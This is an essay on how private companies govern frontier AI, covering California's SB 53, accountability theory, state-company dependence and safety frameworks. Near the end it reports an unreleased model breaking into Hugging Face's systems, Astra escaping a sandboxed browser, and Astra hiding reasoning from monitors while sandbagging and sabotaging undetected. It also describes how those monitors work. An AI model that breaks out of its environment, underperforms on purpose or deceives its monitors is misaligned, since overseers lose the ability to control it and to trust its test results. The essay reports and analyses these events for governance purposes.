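# The role of private companies in governing frontier AI and reducing its risks

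## Background: frontier AI, the companies that build it and what accountability means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Current examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which can write text and computer code, answer questions in most fields of study and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Private companies build nearly all of these models and do much of the governing too. They write their own safety rules, test their models for dangerous abilities and decide when to release them. Governments also test models and pass laws, but they rely heavily on information from the companies. Private governance means rules for AI that private bodies make, check or enforce, with or without state backing.

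### Where the frontier begins

The frontier moves whenever someone trains a better model, but legislators need a threshold that a company can know it has crossed, so several laws base one on computing power. One of them is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in full as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The bill defines a "foundation model" as one that has broad training data and general-purpose output, and that people can adapt to many tasks. Such a model becomes a "frontier model" once its training has used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training in which the model earns rewards for good outputs). An Nvidia H100, a common AI training chip, might sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so one chip would need about 8,000 years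 to reach the threshold, and 30,000 chips would need a little over three months. The law's heaviest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Computing power is a rough proxy for capability. As methods improve, developers can get more capability from the same computation, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold, while an old model above it may be far from the frontier. California's legislators seem to have expected this, since they required the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from January 2027. They also told the department to aim for definitions that someone other than the developer can verify. Such verification is difficult because, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey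 of the field, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models, and outsiders have to estimate the computation from hardware and usage patterns.

### The companies

The Stanford survey also shows that companies dominate the field. It uses a list of "notable" models that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, companies produced 87 on their own and universities produced one. Developers in the United States produced 50, those in China 30 and those in Europe two. OpenAI alone released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", and Epoch does not claim that its list is complete, so I would read these figures as evidence of who builds serious models in general.

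Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the safety practices of nine leading AI developers. The institute is a US non-profit. Five of the companies are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and Mistral is French. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that xAI is now called SpaceXAI and that Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The full edition of the index, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), describes Mistral as Europe's top AI company and places it last on safety.

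Three is probably too low a count for China. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Fried, 2026) quotes an analysis by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. Moonshot, ByteDance and MiniMax, for example, all had models on Epoch's list for 2025. According to the same analysis, these developers release models with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and run a copy. A developer can do little to enforce its own rules on a copy that somebody else runs.

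### The risks that the rules address

Rules for frontier AI concentrate on a few severe dangers. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

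- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

As worded, the cyber clause covers only a model that attacks more or less on its own. It does not cover a criminal who directs a model step by step through a break-in, even though Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools to assist their cyber operations. The law also excludes information that the public can find elsewhere in much the same form, such as in a textbook.

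Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop biological weapons. The third danger, loss of control, means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control. The companies' safety frameworks address similar dangers. In these published documents, a developer describes which dangerous abilities it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Bengio and colleagues also discuss wider effects on jobs and human autonomy, which SB 53's definition does not cover.

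### Three kinds of regulation

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has often had to decide whether to let an industry regulate itself. Ofcom's *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008) distinguishes three approaches, and British advertising has an example of each.

In self-regulation, an industry runs its own scheme without formal oversight from government or a regulator. Posters and newspaper advertisements in Britain are regulated this way. According to *Self-regulation and co-regulation*, by the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the advertising industry writes the code and pays for the system, and the ASA, an independent body that the industry set up, investigates complaints.

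In co-regulation, industry and public authorities share the work of regulating, and the authorities usually keep legal powers in reserve. In the UK, for example, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) has regulated television and radio advertisements day to day since November 2004 under a contract from Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom approves major changes to the broadcast code and can take action against a broadcaster that the ASA refers to it.

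Under direct state regulation, which Ofcom calls statutory regulation, legislation or a regulator sets the rules and public authorities enforce them. Britain regulated broadcast advertising this way from the start of commercial television in 1955 until the ASA took over.

A single company's policy for its own products fits awkwardly into this scheme, because Ofcom defines self-regulation as collective and discusses individual companies' good practice under the heading of "no regulation". Each frontier AI developer writes its own safety framework, so a wider definition is more useful here, one that includes a company setting rules for itself and checking its own compliance. The difference between collective and individual self-regulation still matters, because members of a shared scheme have some interest in catching a rival who cheats, while a company with only its own policy has no fellow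 members to catch it. SB 53 is a form of co-regulation, since the state requires large developers to publish and follow a framework but leaves most of the content to them.

Ofcom found that self-regulation is most likely to work when an industry collectively wants a problem solved, can set clear objectives and would choose a solution that meets the public's needs. It is unlikely to work when individual companies gain by staying out or by breaking the agreed code. Frontier AI companies may have that incentive, because a developer that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. The Future of Life Institute gives this kind of competitive pressure as its reason for grading companies.

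### What accountability means

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the European Union, Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. This meaning is narrower than the everyday one, since people often use "accountability" as loose praise for good government.

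A company that decides for itself what to publish and when is not accountable, because it has no obligation to anyone. Transparency helps by giving a forum information to assess, but publishing a document does not oblige any particular body to read it and reach a verdict. Consultation is not accountability either, because it feeds views into a decision beforehand rather than reviewing conduct afterwards.

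Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think that reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens holds that without at least the possibility of sanctions, an actor is merely providing information without committing to anything. But his requirement is fairly easy to meet. Damaging publicity counts as a sanction, as do fines and prosecutions, and the forum need not impose the consequence itself. For example, an ombudsman who cannot enforce a recommendation can rely on parliament to press the minister. The obligation to explain can also be self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit.

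So a voluntary arrangement can be a genuine case of accountability on this definition. The drawback is that a bad headline and a court order both pass, though they are hardly equal in their power to change what a company does. It is therefore worth asking what the consequence would be, as well as whether there is one. Bovens's definition comes down to three questions that apply to any arrangement:

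1. Who must explain their conduct to whom?
2. Who judges it?
3. What follows from a bad judgement?

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relationship at the same points, into explanation, then questioning and judgement, then consequences.

If a passer-by complains to the ASA about a false price claim on a shop's poster, the shop has to justify the claim. The ASA then judges the case. The advertising industry funds the ASA but doesn't run the process. If the ruling goes against the shop, it has to change or withdraw the poster. If it keeps breaking the code, the ASA can refer it to Trading Standards, the local officials who enforce consumer law, though the ASA says this is rarely necessary. The scheme has an answer to all three questions, but the answer to the third, about consequences, depends partly on the state, because the law against misleading advertising applies whether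 or not the shop respects the code.

If there were no ASA or consumer law, and the shop instead posted an "honest pricing policy" on its website, it would not have to explain itself to anyone. It would judge its own compliance, and the only penalty for a breach would be any custom it lost. The policy might be excellent and the shop might follow it fully, but customers would have no way to make it do so.

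A frontier model is also harder to judge than a poster, which anyone can look at. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, by Stanford HAI's count. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability. A forum for frontier AI therefore needs access and technical skill as well as authority. Two government bodies exist largely to provide that access and skill. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for the British government.

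### From the 2023 pledges to the 2026 accord

Nearly all arrangements specific to frontier AI are recent. In July 2023 seven American companies made voluntary safety pledges to the White House. That November governments held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and later summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In 2024 California's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models in August 2025. On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to new models, according to the Washington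 Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Illinois followed California and New York with its own law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that it goes further than theirs by requiring a yearly independent audit. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

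## What states and AI companies need from each other

Governments depend on frontier developers for more than information, and they compete with them for the few people who understand the technology. But the companies need things only a state can provide, such as permits for power lines and warnings about foreign spies, so each side has some leverage over the other.

### Money and computing power

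Chatham House, a London think tank, cites an industry estimate that capital spending by "hyperscalers" will total $527 billion in 2026, or about $1 million a minute. Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. The estimate is early and probably too low by now.

Public budgets for testing AI are tiny by comparison. A letter from House members (2026) puts CAISI's share at $10 million of the $55 million that Congress set aside for AI at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The administration's request for 2027 would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million and pay for 34 new AI posts, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a July hearing. The UK's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical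 staff. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute.

The European Union has allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, according to Chatham House. It has also committed over €20 billion to AI computing, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI website. The table uses exchange rates of $1.30 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro.

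| Public money | Amount | Time the hyperscalers take to spend as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, 2026 | $10 million | 10 minutes |
| CAISI, 2027 request | $27 million | 27 minutes |
| UK AISI, yearly, before the October increase | £66 million | an hour and a half |
| EU enforcement of the AI Act | €1 billion | 19 hours |
| EU computing for AI | over €20 billion | 16 days |

The comparison exaggerates the imbalance. Hyperscalers spend only part of their money on training frontier models. Much of it goes on data centres that serve cloud customers, search and advertising, or that run finished models for users. OpenAI and Anthropic are not hyperscalers and rent much of their computing. CAISI is also a small part of what the US government spends on AI. In July the government pledged $5 billion for AI in public science (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific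 research*). Testing a model also costs far less than building one, so a testing body doesn't need the companies' budgets, just as a food inspectorate doesn't need the food industry's revenue.

The testers may not be able to afford enough staff and computing to keep up with new models. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the unit into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

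China's figures are harder to interpret because the state funds more of the investment. According to Quartz's summary of the 2026 AI Index, private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but Chinese government funds have also put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000.

### Models

Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and 91.6% in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, uses the 2024 figure to contrast AI with the early internet, which began in 1969 as ARPANET, a US Defense Department project. Federal agencies defined the protocols and universities built the foundations, so private firms arriving in the 1990s built on a public design, and the state kept some means of steering it. With AI, the commercial promise was visible early, and a few technology firms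 already had the data and staff, and later the computing power. They built the foundation before governments had thought about how to govern it.

How much a state depends on an AI company also depends on what it could use instead. Developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API. With an API, the customer's software sends requests to a model on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can change the model or cut the customer off. The next most common form of release was open weights without restrictions, which an agency can download and run itself.

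Open-weight models are fairly close behind closed ones, at least in hacking skills. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A government that refused to buy from closed developers would therefore give up perhaps half a year of progress in this area, although many Western agencies would hesitate to use a Chinese model for sensitive work.

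### Skilled people

Britain has built its expertise partly by hiring from the companies. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Such hiring is probably the quickest way for a state to learn how frontier models work, and it means the testers have many former colleagues at the companies whose models they test.

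CAISI has problems that more money alone would not fix. It has had trouble keeping a leader. According to a letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) to the Commerce Secretary, the AI researcher Collin Burns lost the post in April 2026 after four days, and many people blamed the administration's hostility to his former employer. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that in October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House. By then the unit had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though CAISI remains the more familiar name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that in November it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

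### Information about risks

Stanford HAI found that developers became less open about their models in 2025, after improving the year before, and that they rarely report how frontier models score on tests of qualities such as fairness and safety. Chatham House argues that regulators mostly lack the computing power to test frontier models independently, the staff to match the companies' expertise and the legal power to make companies disclose training data or safety results. Regulators therefore rely on what developers report or on access that developers grant voluntarily.

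The point about legal power is now too broad, since California and the European Union both require some disclosure. The other two points still hold, and they limit what disclosure can achieve, because an agency that cannot repeat a company's safety tests has to trust the reported results.

Kim adds that developers do not fully understand their models either. They train a larger model and then find out what it can do. A law can force a company to hand over its test results, but gaining knowledge that nobody has yet takes more research. The developer is usually best placed to do that research because it has the model, including versions it has never released.

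### Why reducing the risks depends on developers

Suppose a government laboratory tests a closed model and finds that it gives useful help with growing a dangerous virus. The laboratory can report this but cannot change the model. The developer can retrain the model to refuse such requests, add a filter that blocks them, watch for accounts that keep trying, limit the model to approved customers, or withdraw it. Each step requires control of the weights or the computers that run the model. A court or a minister might order the company to act, but its engineers would still have to do the work, and they would know better than anyone else whether it had succeeded.

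A state's own defences can depend on AI companies. Britain is spending £100 million on a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply it with up to £200 million in credits for their models.

Software security shows how much a developer's decisions can do and where they stop helping. A model that reads code well can find flaws that would let an attacker into a system. A developer that keeps such a model closed can give it first to the people who maintain widely used software, and withhold it from others until the flaws are fixed. But the UK AISI comparison of open and closed models suggests that this head start lasts only about four to seven months, after which attackers can download a comparable open model.

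The head start also does little good unless people use it to repair flaws. A flaw stays open until somebody writes a correction, tests it and gets users to install it. If AI speeds up only the search, the list of known but unrepaired flaws grows. AI developers cannot clear that list alone, because the software belongs to other people. Public agencies can help coordinate the repairs, but MeriTalk reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had nearly 1,000 fewer staff in 2026 than in January 2025 and faced a proposed budget cut of $707 million. Britain plans to spend £70 million on a new centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in its critical infrastructure.

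### The grand bargain

*The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) starts with what the companies need. Buchanan and Collins both worked on technology in the Biden White House, and Buchanan now advises AI companies, including Anthropic. They accept that private money has served American AI well, because investors expected a profit and paid for work that would once have needed government funding. But they argue that the companies are now running into limits that money alone does not remove.

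AI companies most urgently need governments' help with electricity. Anthropic estimated that the United States would need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. An AI company has an interest in a high estimate, but even half that amount would be large compared with the 29.6 gigawatts that Stanford HAI gives as the present capacity of AI data centres. Companies can pay for power stations, but they need governments to grant permits, shorten environmental assessments and approve transmission lines that cross several US states.

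Immigration is another limit. Buchanan and Collins cite a Georgetown University study in which 70% of the top AI researchers based in the United States were born abroad. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year.

The companies also need protection. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, on charges of passing designs for Google's AI chips to China. Buchanan and Collins think that companies should guard their own networks, but that the government has skills and intelligence no company can match. It could warn companies of hacking attempts and help them vet foreign recruits.

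In return, they want the companies to help the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI, to meet strict security standards if they do such work, and to help officials understand the technology well enough to regulate it. In one early example of this exchange, CAISI, the Department of Energy and Anthropic worked together to find out whether models contain dangerous information about nuclear weapons. Anthropic had the model, but much of what makes an answer dangerous is classified, so the company needed government experts to judge the answers.

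The weak point of the bargain is enforcement. Buchanan and Collins say little about what happens if a company takes the electricity and protection but keeps its test results to itself. The government could in theory withhold permits or electricity. But they also argue that the United States must stay ahead of China, which already generates more than twice as much electricity. The more a government fears losing that race, the more reluctant it will be to slow down its own leading companies, which makes its threats less credible.

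Companies in the industry also want different things. Export controls on advanced chips help American AI developers by holding back their Chinese rivals, but they reduce chip makers' sales. Buchanan and Collins blame heavy lobbying by the industry for the Trump administration's decision to loosen the controls in 2025.

Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, offer a way to sort such dealings. They object to accounts in which states and AI companies are always rivals, and distinguish four modes, with one case for each:

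- The state strengthens companies, for example by removing rules or giving them priority access to chips and energy. The case is American policy in Trump's second term.
- The state restrains companies, through fines, compulsory audits, export controls or limits on their access to public infrastructure. The case is the European Union's digital laws.
- Companies strengthen the state. The case is DeepSeek, whose models Chinese government services use and which censors its answers as Chinese law requires.
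- Companies weaken the state, for example by threatening to move abroad or by keeping secret what a regulator would need to know. The case is Meta, whose platforms Russia used to interfere in the American election of 2016.

The framework makes it easier to see that electricity appears on both sides, because a state that can speed up a grid connection can also delay one. The framework is less useful for tracking how an arrangement changes over time. The British biosecurity laboratory counts as a case of companies strengthening the state, but in five years it may have built all its methods around two suppliers' models. Singh and Reuel acknowledge this limit with the example of a government that gains power from a company's surveillance technology and then comes to depend on it.

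### Whether the dependence is a choice

The grand bargain assumes that the leading companies will keep building the models the state needs. Sitaraman and Pascal reject that premise in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). They were responding to the argument that only America's leading AI companies can keep the country ahead of China, so the government should avoid restraining them. They found this argument in an article by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among other places.

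Sitaraman and Pascal reply that dependence is itself a danger to national security, and that the government can reduce it. A supplier without competitors can raise its prices, because switching is expensive for a customer who has built everything around its product. It can fail, as the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024, and disrupt everyone who relies on it. It can also refuse to provide its service, and they give the example of Elon Musk, who withheld Starlink's satellite service to stop a Ukrainian attack. Musk made that decision as a private citizen, in the middle of a war on which the American government had its own policy.

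They propose that the government build and run some of its own AI and regulate the private industry like a public utility. Two of their proposed rules come from older infrastructure industries. One would stop a company from owning both an essential service and the businesses that need it. The law once barred railways from owning coal companies in this way, because a railway with its own coal would have an incentive to overcharge other mines. The other rule would require chip makers, cloud companies and model developers to serve all customers on equal terms. Buchanan and Collins also use the railways as a model, but they emphasize that private companies built them while the state supplied permits and safety rules.

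Sitaraman and Pascal's argument for a public model would apply even if private models were better. A government that could do some of the work itself would have an alternative when a supplier raised its price or changed its terms, and its engineers could tell when a contractor was overselling.

But their own evidence shows how hard that would be. Three federal programmes they praise as first steps all draw on private companies. The National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing, relies on contributions from the large AI firms, and the Pentagon's shared AI platform runs on a private cloud. "Choice" is therefore the right word for the long run, when a country can train people and build data centres, but it is less apt for an official who needs a frontier model this year. Sitaraman and Pascal also leave aside the debate over open-weight models, which may be the cheapest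 way for a government to gain some independence.

Kim suggests that a government can set terms for AI companies without building AI itself. In the 1990s governments decided which genetically modified crops could enter the food supply and who had to show that they were safe, without trying to outdo the biotechnology companies in making them. Kim would have governments do the same for AI in public services, infrastructure, employment and credit, and set transparency standards for training and testing. Most of these rules take effect when a product reaches the public, so they would do less about internal deployment, where a company uses a powerful model for its own work and may never sell it.

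### States that depend on foreign companies

The US government can threaten its AI suppliers with American law, but most governments buy from companies that answer to another country's laws. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* puts the American share of the world's AI computing power in October 2025 at nearly three-quarters, China's at 15% and Europe's at 5%. A country that relies on foreign models accepts that the supplier may withdraw them and that foreign law may govern its data. If it avoids those models, its economy and armed forces may fall behind.

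Britain shows how hard it is for a state to stop relying on foreign AI. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." The same announcement welcomed credits for the biosecurity laboratory to use American models.

The OECD article proposes that countries pool their resources, as European states did to build the CERN physics laboratory and Airbus. It compares training a model to writing a book and running one to printing copies. Countries could share the high fixed cost of training a model, and each could then run it independently. Some of the equipment already exists, such as Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which has 24,000 AI chips. That is enough to train a model past California's threshold for a frontier model in about four months.

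Passing a legal threshold is much easier than matching the leading companies. The article expected five European "gigafactories" to have over 100,000 chips each by 2027. Half a million chips would be about 3% of the world's present capacity of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, or somewhat more if they are newer than the H100. World capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year. The article also overstates the talent available outside the United States and China. Its count of 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers who come from or work in other countries includes anyone who grew up in Canada or France and now works in San Francisco.

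Dependence on frontier models seems to affect the rules that middle-sized powers are willing to make. Chatham House finds that these countries are less willing to regulate AI strictly because they worry about losing access to the models. It also finds that the British government promised to regulate AI but has concentrated on attracting American investment.

The European Union has more influence over AI companies, because its market is too large for most of them to give up. Singh and Reuel expect companies to apply its rules worldwide rather than run two systems, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Chatham House sees little sign of this in AI so far.

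Countries with spare electricity have another kind of leverage. Buchanan and Collins warn that if American companies cannot get enough power at home, they may build their data centres in the Gulf, where a government could switch them off after a dispute with Washington.

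## How companies govern their own models

In a safety framework, a developer promises to add certain protections if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google followed within a year, and laws in California and the European Union now build on these frameworks. But the companies' own staff still run most of the tests and judge the results.

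### The steps of a framework

A company first chooses which dangers to track. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. A danger qualifies if OpenAI can trace a plausible route from the model's ability to severe harm and can measure that ability. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people could count as catastrophic under California's SB 53, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but it would not be severe under OpenAI's definition. OpenAI leaves lesser harms to its other safety rules.

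Companies differ in which risks they track. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks in 2025, reasoning that persuasion needed remedies across society and did not fit the definition of severe harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes "harmful manipulation", though Google calls the threshold for it exploratory.

OpenAI has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by giving a novice real help in creating a known biological weapon. It is Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them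 during development.

Thresholds are especially hard to write for AI that does AI research. Such AI could bring about every other dangerous ability sooner than anyone had prepared for. One way a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level is by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. Google's highest threshold is AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

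Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. Suppose that developers normally gain threefold a year from more computing power and threefold from better methods, or ninefold together. A doubled rate would then mean an 81-fold gain in a year. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". One problem was whether to count a case in which AI tools made researchers much faster but other factors slowed them down, leaving overall progress level, and Anthropic decided not to count it.

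OpenAI runs automated tests to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, and its safety advisers can then ask experts to examine the model more closely. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to elicit them. Google sets an "alert threshold" meant to show when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

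OpenAI chooses safeguards based on where the harm might come from. It can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse, watching for misuse or limiting access to people it trusts. If the model might act harmfully on its own, OpenAI can restrict its permissions and have other AI systems monitor it. The safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, objects that OpenAI gives no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This seems right, because two honest reviewers could read the same evidence and disagree about whether the remaining risk was small enough, and the framework would give no way to tell which of them had applied it correctly.

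The evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, which can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the decision. OpenAI then publishes the main results, usually in a "system card" that describes the model's tests and safeguards. It reviews the framework at least once a year.

### One model's route to release

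OpenAI first classed a model as Critical in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development and pause any internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

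OpenAI also paused certain training runs, including some of Astra's, after a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The pause lasted two weeks while OpenAI secured its research computers. When it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and it had begun to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it writes and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI reviewers. If an alarm is serious, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitored.

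OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also escaped from a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer.

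OpenAI said in the same announcement that the safeguards were good enough for release. When testers used prompts designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve attempts therefore got past Astra's own training. OpenAI also relies on separate filters, and initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Another test recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in by giving the model a very hard task and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

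OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The company's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and sometimes its sabotage also went undetected. OpenAI responds that it had mostly told the model to hide in these tests, and that Astra breaks fewer safety rules than Sol overall. But monitoring was one of the safeguards that justified the release, and if a model can underperform unnoticed, its test scores are weaker evidence of what it cannot do.

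It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its framework. The 2025 text requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped some training but continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. This arguably complied, because OpenAI did not confirm the Critical rating until September, and by then it had decided what the safeguards should be. On a stricter reading, it should have stopped all work on a possibly Critical model until it had specified those safeguards.

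OpenAI had expected to update its safety framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress, and two weeks later the company judged Astra by the old definition. OpenAI therefore worked out what protections a Critical model needed, built them and approved the result in less than four weeks. *Path to Astra* does not mention what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* outlined the company's protections more fully, from containment during research to monitoring after release.

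### Who decides at each company

The three leading developers divide the decision differently, and they attach different consequences to a crossed threshold.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
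| Who else has power under the framework | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case depends heavily on comparison with rivals | The board, which can reverse a decision | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework |
| Strongest response to a crossed threshold | Delay, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close rivals are demonstrably safe | Halt development until it has specified safeguards | Withhold external release until the remaining risk is acceptable |
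| Allowance for less careful rivals | No promise to delay | May lower its safeguards, on conditions | May treat the added risk as low |

OpenAI's chief executive appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can act without the group's advice. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing leadership's power to override the group.

Google's framework is the least specific about people. It also distinguishes more sharply between release and development. If a model crosses a threshold for misuse, Google must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to the public, but it can keep developing the model as long as it judges the weights secure enough. It can judge this by comparing the model's security with that of similar models.

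Anthropic appoints a Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares the decision with the chief executive. The company now publishes its main safety analysis in a risk report every three to six months, rather than tying it to each release. In the report, it must estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. At least 200 employees see the full text. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

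### The changed promises to pause

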